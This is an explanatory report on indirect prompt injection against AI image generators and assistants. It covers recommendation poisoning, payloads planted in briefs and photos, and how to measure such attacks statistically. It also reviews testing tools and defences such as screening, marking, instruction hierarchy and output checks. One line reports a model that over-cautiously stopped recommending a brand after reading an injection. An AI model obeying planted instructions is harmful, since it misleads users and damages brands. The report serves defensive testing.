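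The second request exploits memory, a feature that carries facts and preferences from one conversation to the next. If the assistant stores the request, it may favour the company weeks later, after the user has forgotten the button. Greshake and colleagues had used the same feature in their pirate test. The button's instruction is an indirect injection, although it reaches the assistant as the user's own message.

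Over 60 days, Microsoft found 50 different prompts of this kind from 31 companies in links sent by email. All were real businesses, including a security vendor, and some had used free tools made for the purpose. The count probably misses buttons whose links nobody emailed.

These figures measure only attempts. Microsoft says that success varied between assistants and over time, and that it could no longer reproduce several behaviours others had reported. It does not say how many users received a biased recommendation. All the documented prompts promoted the company behind them. The report's example of competitor sabotage is hypothetical. In it, a freelancer's assistant keeps recommending one invoicing service over equally good alternatives.

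According to Zhang and colleagues, several online communities have also reported people posting material to manipulate AI answers, and a forum about medical supplements changed its moderation in response to such posts. The researchers then simulated an attack with 460 questions about supplements. In this simulation, altering one page made the agents recommend a fake compound 10% of the time.

Some people in marketing think that companies could use similar methods against each other. In Digiday's *WTF is AI poisoning?*, the head of one search agency describes how a competitor could pay for forum posts, reviews and comparison pages that make a brand look worse. Another executive says that rivals "can't really de-rank you in ChatGPT" but can damage a brand's reputation. Paeng's GPT results are consistent with the claim about de-ranking, at least for planted instructions, but the Opus results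 suggest that it may not hold for every assistant.

According to Search Engine Journal's *The Grounding Wars Are Coming* (June 2026), Google has clarified that its search spam policies also cover attempts to manipulate generative AI answers.

To measure the harm to a real brand, researchers would need to know how often a live assistant recommended it before and after someone planted the text, with a similar brand for comparison. Nestaas and colleagues came close by testing a live chatbot, but they used invented cameras and told the chatbot to search their own website. Microsoft's data covered real companies and real users but did not include recommendation rates.

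## How these attacks are tested for

To find out whether an attack works, a tester runs the same jobs with and without it and compares the outputs. For example, the operator of a poster tool could generate posters from a client's brief with and without a hidden sentence, to see whether the sentence puts unrequested words on them.

### One test from start to finish

The tester first writes down who controls each input. Here the operator controls the system prompt, and an honest designer types the request and uploads the brief. The attacker can add one sentence to the brief but can't change the request or the model. An operator worried about doctored briefs would learn little from an attack that needs more access than this.

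The payload should be harmless, easy to recognise and unlikely to appear by accident. The words "purple teapot" meet all three conditions on a bakery poster. The tester also decides in advance whether only the words count as a success or a picture of a purple teapot does too.

In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) recommend setting out such choices as a threat model that covers what counts as success, the range of goals the attacker might have, and the conditions the attacker works under. They wrote about jailbreaks, but the same three parts apply here. They also warn that a definition can be precise and still be bad, such as one that counts an answer as unsafe whenever it contains the word "hibiscus".

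The tester then collects, say, 200 realistic briefs and runs each one twice, once unchanged and once with the planted sentence. The request, model version and settings stay the same. Shuffling the order of the jobs prevents an update halfway through from affecting only one group. A third run, with a harmless sentence in the same place, would show whether adding any text at all changes the posters. The tester should also save the prompt that the language model writes for the image model. If "purple teapot" is in that prompt but not on the poster, the injection worked on the language model, but the image model failed to draw the words.

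Whoever judges the posters shouldn't know which group each one came from. If the words appear on 24 of the 200 attacked posters and 1 of the 200 others, the tester reports 12% and 0.5%, a difference of 11.5 percentage points.

Testers also have to state what counts as one attempt, because many tools return several pictures for each request. If each picture independently has a 3% chance of showing the payload, a set of four has an 11.5% chance of showing it at least once (1 − 0.97⁴). Chouldechova and colleagues found that a published comparison of two jailbreaks gave one of them 392 chances per request and the other only one. The first had a success rate of 89% and the second 31%. With 392 independent chances, an attack that works 1% of the time would succeed at least once in 98% of cases.

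They also sent Llama 2 7B, an old open model, 160 supposedly harmful requests 50 times each, at a setting that makes answers more random. They used no jailbreak, but their judge counted at least one of the 50 answers as a success for 83% of the requests.

### What each measure can miss

For text, the simplest check is to search the output for the payload. The open-source scanner garak, which sends batches of attacks to language models, does this for its planted-string tests and ignores case by default. The search can count a refusal that quotes the payload as a success, and it would miss a slogan whose initials spell LOSER. Requiring the whole answer to match the payload avoids the first error, but then an insult in the middle of an otherwise normal slogan doesn't count.

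OCR software can extract lettering from pictures before the search. Accepting near matches catches some misspelt words but also some harmless ones, since "closer" is one letter away from "loser".

A CLIP score measures how closely a picture resembles a phrase, so it can help detect a payload that has no fixed spelling, such as a hat added to a portrait. An average score doesn't show how many pictures contain the hat. The tester can estimate that number by finding the score that only 1% of the clean pictures exceed, then reporting how many attacked pictures exceed it. This estimate still depends on resemblance to the phrase, so it can miss a small logo in a corner, which may barely change the score.

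A judge model can assess the words and the scene together and answer a specific question, such as whether a poster contains a brand that the request didn't mention. Its answers depend on the wording of that question. A judge that reads pictures may also follow instructions printed in them, so an injection aimed at the generator could affect the test.

Erez, Hofman and colleagues (2026), in *When Scanners Lie*, measured how much test results for text depend on the choice of judge. They ran 25 categories of garak's attacks on three language models, including GPT-5-mini, and collected about 23,000 answers. They marked each answer twice, once with garak's own detectors, which mostly follow fixed rules, and once with Grok-4.1 as a judge model. The two verdicts differed on more than 5% of the answers in 22 categories, and on more than half in six.

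The researchers used a third model, GPT-5.2, to decide which evaluator was right. Across the 22 categories, garak's detectors agreed with it 72% of the time and Grok-4.1 89%. The table shows some of the differences between categories.

| Attack category | garak's detectors | Grok-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions embedded in other text | 89.3% | 91.3% |
| Slurs, bullying and similar content | 79.0% | 96.3% |
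| False claims | 2.0% | 93.7% |
| Leaked training text | 88.0% | 79.0% |

The detectors did almost as well as the judge model on embedded instructions, the category closest to indirect injection, probably because a successful attack of this kind often produces a fixed string, which software can easily find. Deciding whether a sentence is a slur or a false claim requires more interpretation. A majority vote of three judge models reached 88.1%, slightly worse than Grok-4.1 alone.

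These accuracy figures mostly measure agreement between language models. Erez, one of the study's own researchers, labeled 200 answers himself and agreed with the referee on 93% of them. That supports using the referee in place of a human rater, though labels from several independent raters would be stronger evidence.

Human raters are the best measure of what an audience will notice, but they are slow. Raters who know the possible payloads will also find more of them than a customer would, so a useful test includes some raters who know what to look for and others who only say whether they would publish the output.

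A judge model can miss a hidden shape that is plain to a customer. The model normally receives one full-size file, in which fine detail dominates, while the customer may first see the image as a thumbnail on a phone or a poster across the street, where the shape stands out. A test for hidden shapes should therefore include small and blurred copies of the image and at least a few human viewers.

The just noticeable difference, which the faint-logo study used, estimates whether the user could have seen a mark in the carrier before uploading it. The formula describes an average viewer, so it may not hold for someone who zooms in or has unusually good eyesight. Testers can check visibility directly by showing people pairs of pictures, one clean and one marked, and asking which is marked. People who are guessing will usually be right between 40 and 60 times in 100 independent choices. This test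 doesn't apply to the output, where the attacker wants the payload to be visible.

### From flagged pictures to a true rate

A judge's mistakes can account for most of a reported success rate. Suppose a tester runs 200 attacked jobs and the judge flags 10 of the pictures, or 5%. On pictures with known answers, the same judge catches 90% of real insertions and wrongly flags 3% of clean images. If p is the true share of pictures with the payload, the flagged share is made up of correct flags and false alarms:

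0.9p + 0.03(1 − p) = 0.05

0.87p = 0.02

p ≈ 0.023

The true rate is about 2.3%, less than half the raw figure. About 4.6 of the 200 pictures contain the payload. The judge flags 4.1 of those and wrongly flags 5.9 of the rest, so more than half of its flags are false alarms.

The 2.3% estimate is uncertain. Ten flags in 200 jobs give a 95% confidence interval of 2.4% to 9.0% for the long-run flag rate. After the same correction, the true rate could be anywhere from zero to 6.9%. The estimate also depends heavily on the judge's 3% false-alarm rate. It would be 4.5% if the judge flagged 1% of clean images, and zero if it flagged 5%. A tester who had checked the judge on only 100 clean images couldn't rule out either false-alarm rate.

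Matched clean jobs help because the false alarms cancel when the tester subtracts one flag rate from the other:

difference in flag rates = (0.9 − 0.03) × difference in true rates

This works only if the judge makes the same kinds of mistakes in both groups. An attack may make the mistakes differ by leaving stray letters or odd backgrounds that the judge misreads. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example with two systems that both fail 50% of the time and a judge that is 80% accurate on each. The judge misses more failures than it wrongly flags for one system and does the reverse for the other, so the first appears to fail 46% of the time and the second 60%.

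In Tu and colleagues' scenes, GPT-5.2 named 3.3% of the hidden characters. A judge that caught hidden shapes at that rate and wrongly flagged 3% of clean pictures would flag about seven posters in a batch of 200 that all contain a symbol, and about six in a batch of 200 with none. Those counts are too close for any correction to recover the true share of posters with symbols.

A result of zero needs the same care. Suppose the judge is perfect and finds no insertion in 200 independent jobs. If the true rate is p, the chance of this happening is (1 − p)²⁰⁰. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

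p = 1 − 0.05^(1/200) ≈ 0.015

The attack could therefore still work about 1.5% of the time. At that rate, a doctored template that customers used 1,000 times would spoil about 15 posters. To lower the bound to 0.1%, the tester would need about 3,000 jobs without an insertion. *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (2025) argues that small samples make many comparisons between systems unreliable, and uses a two-sided interval that would put the bound here at 1.8%. Both figures are valid, but a report should state whether its bound is one-sided or two-sided. Either way, the bound applies only to the attack and the kinds of briefs tested, so running one brief 200 times would mainly measure how well the attack works on that brief.

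### Faults in the design

A test with a good judge and enough jobs can still mislead if its prompts were chosen to suit the attack, which is a common fault. The faint-logo study openly used such prompts, so its rates don't apply to ordinary customers. An operator can avoid this by drawing test jobs at random from its customers' past requests, with their permission.

Prompts can also fail to test what their labels suggest. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a set of requests that an earlier study had written to break AI companies' rules. Ten of the requests were about political activities. The researchers judged that answering one of these would clearly break OpenAI's policy, and they considered seven borderline and two clearly harmless. A brand test would have the same fault if it asked an assistant to compare lemonades and then counted every mention of a rival brand as sabotage.

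A missing baseline matters most for distorted logos and misspelt words, which generators produce anyway, and least for "purple teapot".

Many tests use a single fixed attack. Developers can train a model to resist a well-known wording, and a low success rate is then weak evidence that the model would resist a different attack. NIST describes public competitions in which participants develop new attacks against models and their defences. These competitions measure what determined people can achieve, though the success rate depends on who enters and how often they try. A fixed set of attacks is still useful for checking whether an update has made a tool worse at resisting them.

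The hardest fault to avoid in these tests is relying on a harmless payload. A model that prints "purple teapot" may refuse to print a slur, so the test can overstate the risk of open hate speech. It may be quite accurate for the risk of printing "loser" or a rival's name, which safety training is less likely to block. A careful tester would add a mild insult as a second payload and report the two success rates separately.

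Two results in AVID (2026), a public database of AI vulnerabilities, show how much the payload can matter. Both come from garak scans of rnj-1-instruct, an open model from Essential AI, with 256 attempts each. The attacks succeeded in 85.5% of attempts with a string about hating humans and 46.1% with a string about killing them. The 39-point gap is far too large to be chance, but garak uses only a selection of the possible attacks, so different wordings could explain part of it. In 2022, GPT-3 also printed the string about hate more often than the one about killing. On another open model, Kimi-K2-Instruct-0905, AVID reports that the string about hate succeeded in 61.7% of attempts.

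### What the testing tools cover

Three widely used tools offer parts of the test described above. garak comes closest to that test for offensive words in text. Its planted-string tests reuse Perez and Ribeiro's attacks from 2022, including both hostile strings. An example configuration in NVIDIA's *Create an Auditor Configuration* runs them along with tests for slurs and for instructions embedded in other text. All of these tests target language models, so none would detect a word or logo in a picture.

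garak's *Detector Quality Metrics* explains how the developers check the detectors against labelled answers. Precision is the share of flagged answers that are real hits, and recall is the share of real hits that the detector flags. The F1 score combines them:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The developers haven't evaluated every detector this way. Precision also depends on how common real hits are. In the worked example, the judge had 90% recall but only about 41% precision, because so few pictures contained the payload. A precision or F1 score measured on a balanced set of examples therefore doesn't apply to a tool that rarely fails.

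PyRIT, Microsoft's open-source testing toolkit, can work with pictures as well as text. Microsoft's *OpenAI Image Target* gives examples that send requests to an OpenAI image model and use a judge model to check each result against a yes-or-no question. The first two requests are for a pirate raccoon working as a baker and a café in Paris, and the third is to edit the raccoon into the café. PyRIT reports each correct picture as a successful attack because it counts any output that matches the stated objective as a success.

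A tester could replace the objective with "the picture contains the words purple teapot" and put the planted material in an uploaded image. CyberProof, a security company, describes PyRIT tests that plant instructions in outside data, such as a stored file that a model has to summarise. The toolkit has most of the parts for testing indirect injection into pictures, but Microsoft's image examples don't combine them. The three example jobs took between 41 and 55 seconds each. At that speed, running 200 jobs with an attack and 200 without, one after another, would take about five hours.

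NVISO's *An introduction to automated LLM red teaming* (2026) describes how Promptfoo, another testing tool, uses one language model to write attacks and another to grade the answers. Promptfoo's *Red Team Plugins* lists 157 test modules, including ones for insults, profanity, indirect injection and poisoned documents. The closest module to a test for acrostics tries to make the model produce profanity through innocent-looking wordplay. Some modules test how a model handles unsafe pictures it receives, but none tests for words, shapes or logos planted in pictures it generates.

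The tool covers brand harm better in text. Promptfoo's *Competitors Plugin* checks whether a company's assistant mentions a rival or, in a looser setting, endorses one. It could catch Fernhill's recipe assistant recommending another lemonade, but it wouldn't show that a general shopping assistant had stopped recommending Fernhill. Showing that requires comparing many answers with and without the planted text.

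To test for indirect injection with Promptfoo, the tester specifies which part of the prompt contains untrusted data. Promptfoo's *Indirect Prompt Injection* gives the example of a travel assistant whose system prompt includes the user's name. The software generates hostile values for the name and checks whether they influence the answer. A poster tool's operator could mark the client's brief as untrusted in the same way. Promptfoo also accepts custom rules, such as one against words that the designer didn't request.

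Promptfoo's *Automated Jailbreaking Techniques with DALL-E* (2024) rewrote forbidden requests until OpenAI's image model accepted them. It tested jailbreaks by the user rather than prompt injection. OpenAI retired DALL·E 2 and DALL·E 3 on 12 May 2026.

### What developers and vendors report

Developers' reports on image models focus on whether users can get forbidden pictures, so they give operators little information about planted ones. For example, neither of OpenAI's two system cards for ChatGPT Images includes a test with retrieved pages. Version 2.5 added templates and shared prompts, which can carry one person's material into another person's job, so they would be good places to start an injection test. It also keeps more of the source picture's details when it edits, which users want but which could help an unwanted mark survive.

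Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Flash Image Model Card* (2026) covers a model released in February. Its list of known limits includes that the model infrequently copies parts of the user's input image into the result, and that ink from marks drawn on a picture can persist after an edit. Either could put a stranger's mark into a finished picture without any attack. A tester who uses a doctored photo therefore needs a control for ordinary copying, such as the same mark in a photo where the requested edit gives the model no reason to use it.

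OpenAI also publishes a guide for developers who want to test image generation and editing. It divides the test software into test cases, a component that runs the model and saves its output, and graders that score the pictures. It advises setting strict pass-or-fail requirements before measuring quality. One such requirement could be that the picture contains no words, symbols or brands that the request didn't call for, but an operator would have to write it and measure the grader's errors.

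White Circle says it tests for injections that introduce offensive words, shapes or brand sabotage "hidden in output layers". This covers more of the subject than the three open tools do, but the company's page doesn't explain what an output layer is, describe the method or give any results. A buyer should ask which inputs the attacker controlled, how often the same content appeared without an attack, and how many hidden shapes the judge missed. The company also says it turns test results into filters. Its customers should ask for a second test with new attacks, because a filter built from the first test would probably block the attacks used in that test.

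## Defences and how well they hold

An operator can defend a generator at four points: before the model receives an upload, inside the model, after it produces an output, and in the design of the product around it. Researchers have tested these defences mostly on chatbots and on agents that operate other software, so the results apply only partly to generated posters and logos.

### Screening uploads

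The simplest check on an uploaded brief is to search it for phrases from a list of known attacks. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, which the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published in December 2025, David C warns developers about such lists because an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways.

A trained classifier can catch new wordings, but it also makes mistakes on honest text. *Defense Against Indirect Prompt Injection via Tool Result Parsing* (2026) tested one on agents built on open models. With gpt-oss-120b, the classifier cut the attack success rate from 26.5% to 4.1%, but it also cut the share of tasks the agent completed when not under attack from 61.9% to 39.2%. With Qwen3-32B, that share fell from 83.5% to 37.1%, and drops this large would make the classifier impractical for most design tools.

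Classifiers also struggle with planted text that looks like the document around it. According to *PARSE* (2026), Meta's Llama Guard 4 gives a strong signal for openly unsafe content but can't detect instructions that imitate legitimate professional writing. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) describes the same problem with filters between an agent and the outside world, and compares detecting these attacks to detecting a lie. A line in a client's brief asking for the words "purple teapot" under the loaf looks like any other design request.

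Text hidden from human readers is easier to find. A PDF normally stores its words separately from the appearance of the page, so the operator can turn each page into a picture, run OCR on it and compare the result with the stored words. White type on a white page will be in the stored text but missing from the OCR result. This check would also flag some innocent material, such as image descriptions for blind readers. It would miss a sentence planted in ordinary print on page 14 of a long brief, where a busy designer might never look.

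*Repeat-After-Me* (2026) compared several simple defences against attacks that use words in photographs, including warnings in the system prompt, heavy JPEG compression, shrinking and re-enlarging the picture, and OCR. The OCR methods reduced attack success most consistently. The best of them, combined with a reminder of the user's task, left attack success rates of 21%, 6% and 5% on three models. These attacks tried to make a model call a tool, so the rates may differ for attacks that plant a word in a picture.

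Faint letters may need a contrast adjustment before OCR can read them. An operator could then cover the detected letters before passing the photo to an image generator, but this would also cover the text on menus and real badges.

### Detecting malicious images with DE-FIVE

OCR can't find an instruction that contains no letters, and an attacker can compute small pixel changes that steer a model much as a sentence would. *DE-FIVE* (Zhong, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) proposes a detector for such images. It needs no training, only a small set of known malicious images.

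Part of the detector examines only the uploaded picture. A Fourier transform describes a picture as a sum of waves, with low frequencies for gradual changes of light and high frequencies for fine detail. Computed pixel changes can disturb the normal balance of these frequencies, so DE-FIVE measures the ratio of high-frequency to low-frequency energy and how evenly the picture's content spreads across the frequencies, then averages the two.

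The rest of the detector uses the model's image encoder, which turns pictures into vectors. DE-FIVE hides random parts of the picture 50 times, averages the resulting vectors and subtracts the vector for the complete picture. This shows how the vector shifts when parts are missing. The detector then measures how closely the shift resembles the average shift for 32 known malicious pictures. The final score is:

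score = α × Fourier score + (1 − α) × encoder score

For indirect injection, the researchers set α to 0.2, the value that gave the best results.

The DE-FIVE paper reports only AUROC, the probability that a random malicious picture scores higher than a random clean one, and gives no detection or false-alarm rates. Guessing would give an AUROC of 50%. DE-FIVE reached 95.35% on LLaVA-1.6, an open model from 2024, compared with 92.87% for the best earlier method.

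Many combinations of detection and false-alarm rates could produce that figure. If the scores for clean and malicious pictures followed bell curves of equal width, a threshold that wrongly flagged 5% of clean pictures would catch about 77% of malicious ones, and one that wrongly flagged 1% would catch only about 52%.

The test also had too few clean images to give a reliable false-alarm rate. It used 300 malicious images but only 25 clean ones, so misjudging one clean image would change the rate by 4 percentage points. A service that receives thousands of clean uploads a day needs a much more precise figure.

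An operator that rents a commercial model normally has no access to its image encoder. The Fourier part alone reached an AUROC of 86.52%. All the attacks aimed to change a written answer, such as its language or sentiment, or to add spam. The study doesn't cover printed words, faint logos or generated pictures. In the test by Sun and colleagues, repainting the background prevented most faint logos but altered the user's picture.

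### Marking untrusted text

Spotlighting marks untrusted text so that a model can distinguish it from instructions. *RAISED* (2026) describes a version in which the developer puts « and » around everything a tool returns and adds a line to the system prompt telling the model not to follow instructions between those marks. This needs no retraining. *LLMail-Inject* (2025), which reports on a public attack challenge, used marks with a random ending and replaced each space in the text with a random string, which makes the marking hard for an attacker to imitate.

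A related method, prompt sandwiching, repeats the user's request after the untrusted text, which makes the input longer each time. The table shows attack success rates for both methods in the agent test used for the classifier.

| Model | No defence | Marking | Repeating the request |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 26.5% | 23.3% | 14.8% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 22.2% | 13.2% | 11.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | 29.8% | 25.1% | 16.9% |

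Repeating the request worked better on all three models. Both methods had little effect on ordinary tasks, lowering the share completed by at most about 6 percentage points. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), the two methods did far better against a fixed set of attacks, with attack success rates as low as 1%.

*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) proves that marking can't guarantee security by itself. If the marking never turns two different texts into the same marked text, it is reversible, so for any model that obeys the original text, there is a possible model that obeys the marked text in the same way. Marking gives security only if the model obeys nothing inside the marks, which the proof has to assume. In a design tool, such a model would also ignore legitimate requests inside the marks, such as the client's request for navy blue.

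### Ranking instructions by source

Developers can also train a model to give some sources priority over others. *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (2026) summarises work from 2024 that trained models to follow compatible instructions and ignore conflicting ones from lower-ranking sources.

Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, applied a newer form of this training to OpenAI's GPT-5-Mini. Their ranking is the usual one, from the provider's rules down to the output of tools. The model starts with the set of all possible answers, B₀, and narrows it one source at a time. If Cᵢ is the set of answers that satisfy source i, then:

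Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ if any answers remain, otherwise Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁

Suppose Fernhill's slogan tool has a rule against naming other drinks companies, and a fetched page contains an instruction to praise a rival by name. No slogan can satisfy both, so the model should ignore the page's instruction. But if the page asks for a slogan that begins with "purple teapot", the formula allows it because no higher-priority instruction forbids it. A trained model might still ignore the request, but the operator would be safer with an explicit rule against words that the designer didn't request.

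To train the model, the researchers wrote tasks with simple rules that a short program can check, such as not swearing and not mentioning competitors. Another language model plays the attacker. It writes a conflicting message, tries it on the model in training and revises it. The program then grades the answers from the model in training.

Across 16 tests, the share of answers that kept to the higher-ranking rules rose from 84.1% to 94.1%. Against people who adapted their attacks, it rose from 63.8% to 88.2%. This is a strong result, though OpenAI was testing its own model and about one attempt in eight still succeeded. The model became slightly worse at ordinary conversation. Its win rate against o1, an older OpenAI model, fell from 71% to 66%, and its score for users' preferences fell from 0.46 to 0.40.

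None of these marking or ranking results came from generated images. Both methods could help when a language model writes the prompt for an image model, because that is a text task, but a tester would have to check the finished pictures. In CLIP-guided generators, telling the model to ignore text in the source image had no measurable benefit. Retraining the layers that draw lettering worked on pictures, but it also garbled harmless words. Caution can also backfire in text. For example, Claude Opus 4.6 stopped recommending Edifier after reading an instruction to promote it.

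### Checking the output

Checking the finished output works the same way whether the payload came from a brief, a photo or a tampered model. In the ToxicBench tests, OCR with a toxicity classifier caught as many as 91% of the pictures, but it can miss distorted letters and insults made of ordinary words. Most image moderation tools missed nearly all hidden symbols in unblurred pictures.

An operator can compare the words in the image with the words in the request, which avoids having to decide what is offensive. If a designer asked for "Fresh bread daily" and OCR finds "Fresh bread daily purple teapot", the extra words are enough reason to hold the poster. The same check would catch brand sabotage that contains no offensive words, such as "now with real gravel" on a cereal box. But generators often add street signs and shop names to a scene, which would cause false alarms. The check also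 fails if the designer asked the tool to write the slogan, because the request then has no wording to compare.

Searching text for brand names, or images for logos, catches obvious cases. It misses descriptions that identify a brand without naming it, such as a contoured bottle with a red label and white script. A judge model can look for these, but it costs more to run and makes its own errors.

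Human reviewers can catch much of what software misses, but at 20 seconds per picture, checking 10,000 pictures would take about 56 hours. In October 2026, US officials disagreed over a similar problem with AI agents. MeriTalk's *Agencies Urge AI Agent Access Limits, Weigh Human Oversight* (2026) quotes a Customs and Border Protection official who wanted a person always involved and an Agriculture Department official who doubted that agencies had enough staff for that. A design company could reserve human review for work that is about to go to print or reach a large audience.

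### Removing a brand from a model's text

A text generator may name a famous brand without any attack, because the brand was common in its training data. *LLM Unbranding* (Ożóg, Wojciechowska and colleagues, September 2026) tested ways to remove such mentions, and indirect cues such as slogans and distinctive packaging, while keeping the answers useful.

Their method, MUTE, searches for a good system prompt and leaves the model itself unchanged. A language model writes up to 24 candidate prompts telling the target model to avoid one brand. The researchers test each candidate and have the language model write variations on the best five, for three more rounds. They score each candidate with:

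F = 2(1 − L)R / ((1 − L) + R)

L is the share of answers to brand-related questions that reveal the brand, and R is the share of unrelated questions that the model answers correctly. A prompt that made the model refuse every question would have an R of zero, so it would score zero.

The researchers tested 20 brands on four open models. The table compares the original models, a simple handwritten instruction to avoid the brand, and MUTE.

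| Model | Brand named: original | Simple instruction | MUTE | Indirect cues: original | Simple instruction | MUTE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 50.5% | 2.6% | 1.2% | 37.1% | 22.4% | 10.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 46.7% | 12.9% | 8.2% | 37.2% | 20.2% | 21.5% |
| Qwen3-14B | 59.5% | 19.9% | 7.1% | 42.3% | 23.0% | 13.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 53.8% | 19.8% | 9.0% | 40.0% | 20.1% | 10.3% |

Much of the improvement came from telling the model to avoid the brand. On Mistral, that instruction alone removed slightly more indirect cues than MUTE did. Four methods that retrained the models achieved much less.

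Ożóg and colleagues describe MUTE as selective, but it appears from their figures to suppress other brands too. On Qwen3-8B, the share of answers that named any brand fell from 76.6% to 16.4%. Subtracting the answers that named the target brand shows that the share naming only other brands fell from about 23% to 7%, which could be a problem for a shopping assistant. On Mistral, accuracy on general-knowledge questions also fell, from 63.8% to 51.1%.

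MUTE addresses leakage rather than attack. The test questions contain no planted instructions, and Ożóg and colleagues say their results don't guarantee suppression under adversarial prompts. MUTE's protection is a system prompt, which an injected instruction may override. The operator also has to name each brand in advance, so an unlisted rival would not be covered. Reducing ordinary mentions could still help a tester, because a planted mention is easier to detect against a baseline rate of 9% than one of 54%.

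### Designing the product to limit the damage

Some protections work even when an attack goes undetected. The NCSC article recommends safeguards in ordinary software that limit what a system can do, whatever the model produces. It also endorses a rule from an online discussion involving Simon Willison: when a model processes material from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's level.

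A poster tool could apply this by keeping the client's brief away from the image generator. A separate language model would read the brief and fill in a form with fields for colour, size and headline. Ordinary software would then accept only a valid colour code and a size from a fixed list. Unlike a colour code, a headline can contain an insult, so the designer would have to approve it before the tool used it.

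*Defense Against Indirect Prompt Injection via Tool Result Parsing* tested a related method for agents that parses tool results before the agent uses them. With an added check, the method cut attack success to 0.5% on gpt-oss-120b and 0.1% on Qwen3-32B. But the agents completed fewer ordinary tasks, 48.5% instead of 61.9% on gpt-oss-120b and 45.4% instead of 83.5% on Qwen3-32B.

Limiting what users can change has a similar drawback. If a template locks everything except the headline and one photograph, a prankster has fewer places to put an insult, but honest customers can also change less. The operator still has to check the template, since a guide image inside it could contain a faint symbol.

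Agents need limits on their actions too. Help Net Security's *Your AI agent's system prompt is not a security control* (2026) describes guidance from specialists at Amazon Web Services and the SANS Institute, a security training organisation. They recommend blocking every tool call that the operator hasn't specifically allowed and sending high-impact actions to a person. In the parsing study, limiting an agent's tools cut attack success on gpt-oss-120b from 26.5% to 5.7% without reducing ordinary performance.

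Narrow permissions protect a generator less than they protect an email assistant. An operator can keep an attacker from stealing emails by forbidding the assistant to send anything, but can't remove a poster tool's ability to draw posters, which is all an attacker needs to put an insult on one. Narrow permissions can still stop the tool from publishing the poster before anyone has checked it.

### Placing the logo after generation

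The most reliable way to get a logo right is to have ordinary software add it to the finished image. The software stores an approved file and combines it with the generated picture, pixel by pixel:

final pixel = a × logo pixel + (1 − a) × generated pixel

The value a is 1 inside an opaque logo, 0 outside it and between 0 and 1 at the edges. Where a is 1, nothing the model drew can show through.

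Pasting an approved logo file into the place reserved for it rules out a bent letter, a missing part or a rival's design there. This works only if the attacker cannot replace the approved file and no editing model alters the picture afterwards, because it might redraw the logo.

The rest of the picture is still at risk. The background could contain a hate symbol, a mug on the table could carry a rival's badge, or a caption could insult the company. A perfect logo may even increase the harm by making the poster look official. The operator still needs to check the whole picture after adding the logo.

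Ordinary software can add captions in the same way, which prevents misspellings and extra words inside the caption box. This doesn't help if a language model wrote a bad caption, such as the bakery slogan whose initials spell LOSER. The method also suits flat designs best, because a logo on a crumpled shirt has to follow the folds, which takes more work.

### Provenance marks

Provenance marks record where a picture came from. C2PA, an open standard from a group of technology and media companies, attaches a signed record to the file. The record contains a hash, a short code that changes if the picture changes, and details such as which program made the picture. The software signs the record with a secret key, and other people can use the matching public key to check that nobody has altered the picture or the record since. SynthID, from Google DeepMind, adds an invisible pattern to the pixels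 that a detector can look for.

Neither signatures nor invisible watermarks check what a picture shows. If a generator draws an insult on a poster and then signs the file, the signature is valid because the picture did come from that generator. An invisible watermark would likewise confirm that an AI tool made the poster.

The marks are more useful after a complaint. A signed C2PA record can help an operator show that somebody altered a poster after it left the tool. It may also list the source files, which could help trace a doctored photo. But a screenshot doesn't keep the record, so a missing record doesn't show that a picture came from somewhere else.

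### When the attacker adapts

The main objection to many of these defences is that researchers tested them on fixed attacks, while a real attacker can change the attack until it works. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, adapting the attacks raised success rates against marking and repeating the request from as low as 1% to above 95%. Participants in a separate test found 265 successful attacks against marking and 178 against repeating the request.

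According to *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026), a 2025 study got past all eight published defences against indirect injection that it tested, with success rates above 50%. The low attack success rates in *Repeat-After-Me* and high detection scores in *DE-FIVE* are therefore weak evidence of protection against a determined attacker, since neither study tested attacks adapted to its defences. Image checks face the same problem, as the network that reconstructs shapes hidden with one ControlNet mostly failed on images from another.

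These studies may overstate the danger from a stranger who plants one sentence in a brief, because such an attacker may never see the resulting poster or learn why an attempt failed. If the design tool is public, however, the attacker could open an account and practise first. David C suggests logging inputs and outputs and watching for failed attempts, because attackers will probably have to refine their attacks before they succeed.

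Supporters of layered defences reply that an attacker has to get past several different checks at once. *LLMail-Inject* combined marking with three kinds of detector in its challenge, and an attack had to evade all of them. *Beyond Pattern Matching* argues that checks should rely on different kinds of evidence, and that lasting defences tend to use things an attacker can't easily change, such as where a text came from.

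If an upload check misses 20% of attacks and an output check misses 30%, 6% get through both when their failures are independent. If both checks fail on the same attacks, as they might with a mild insult in ordinary wording, up to 20% get through. False alarms also accumulate across checks. The three detectors in *LLMail-Inject* each flagged fewer than 5% of harmless emails, but together they could flag nearly 15%.

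### Whether injection can be eliminated

Developers and security agencies do not expect to eliminate prompt injection with current language models. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) compares it to scams and says it is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". The company expects continued testing and retraining to reduce the risk. In the NCSC article that same month, David C wrote that prompt injection may never be completely preventable in the way SQL injection is.

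Little had changed by mid-2026. In May, the US cybersecurity agency CISA (2026) announced guidance on adopting AI agents carefully, issued jointly with five other agencies from the US, Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the UK. In June, *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* (Poireault, 2026) reported that OWASP's Ariel Fogel had called prompt injection an "unresolved problem" in the architecture of generative AI.

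David C concludes from this that a language model may be the wrong tool if a system can't tolerate the remaining risk. A bakery can probably tolerate an occasional bad draft that a designer throws away, but it would have much less reason to let the same tool print onto 100,000 bread bags without anyone checking the design.
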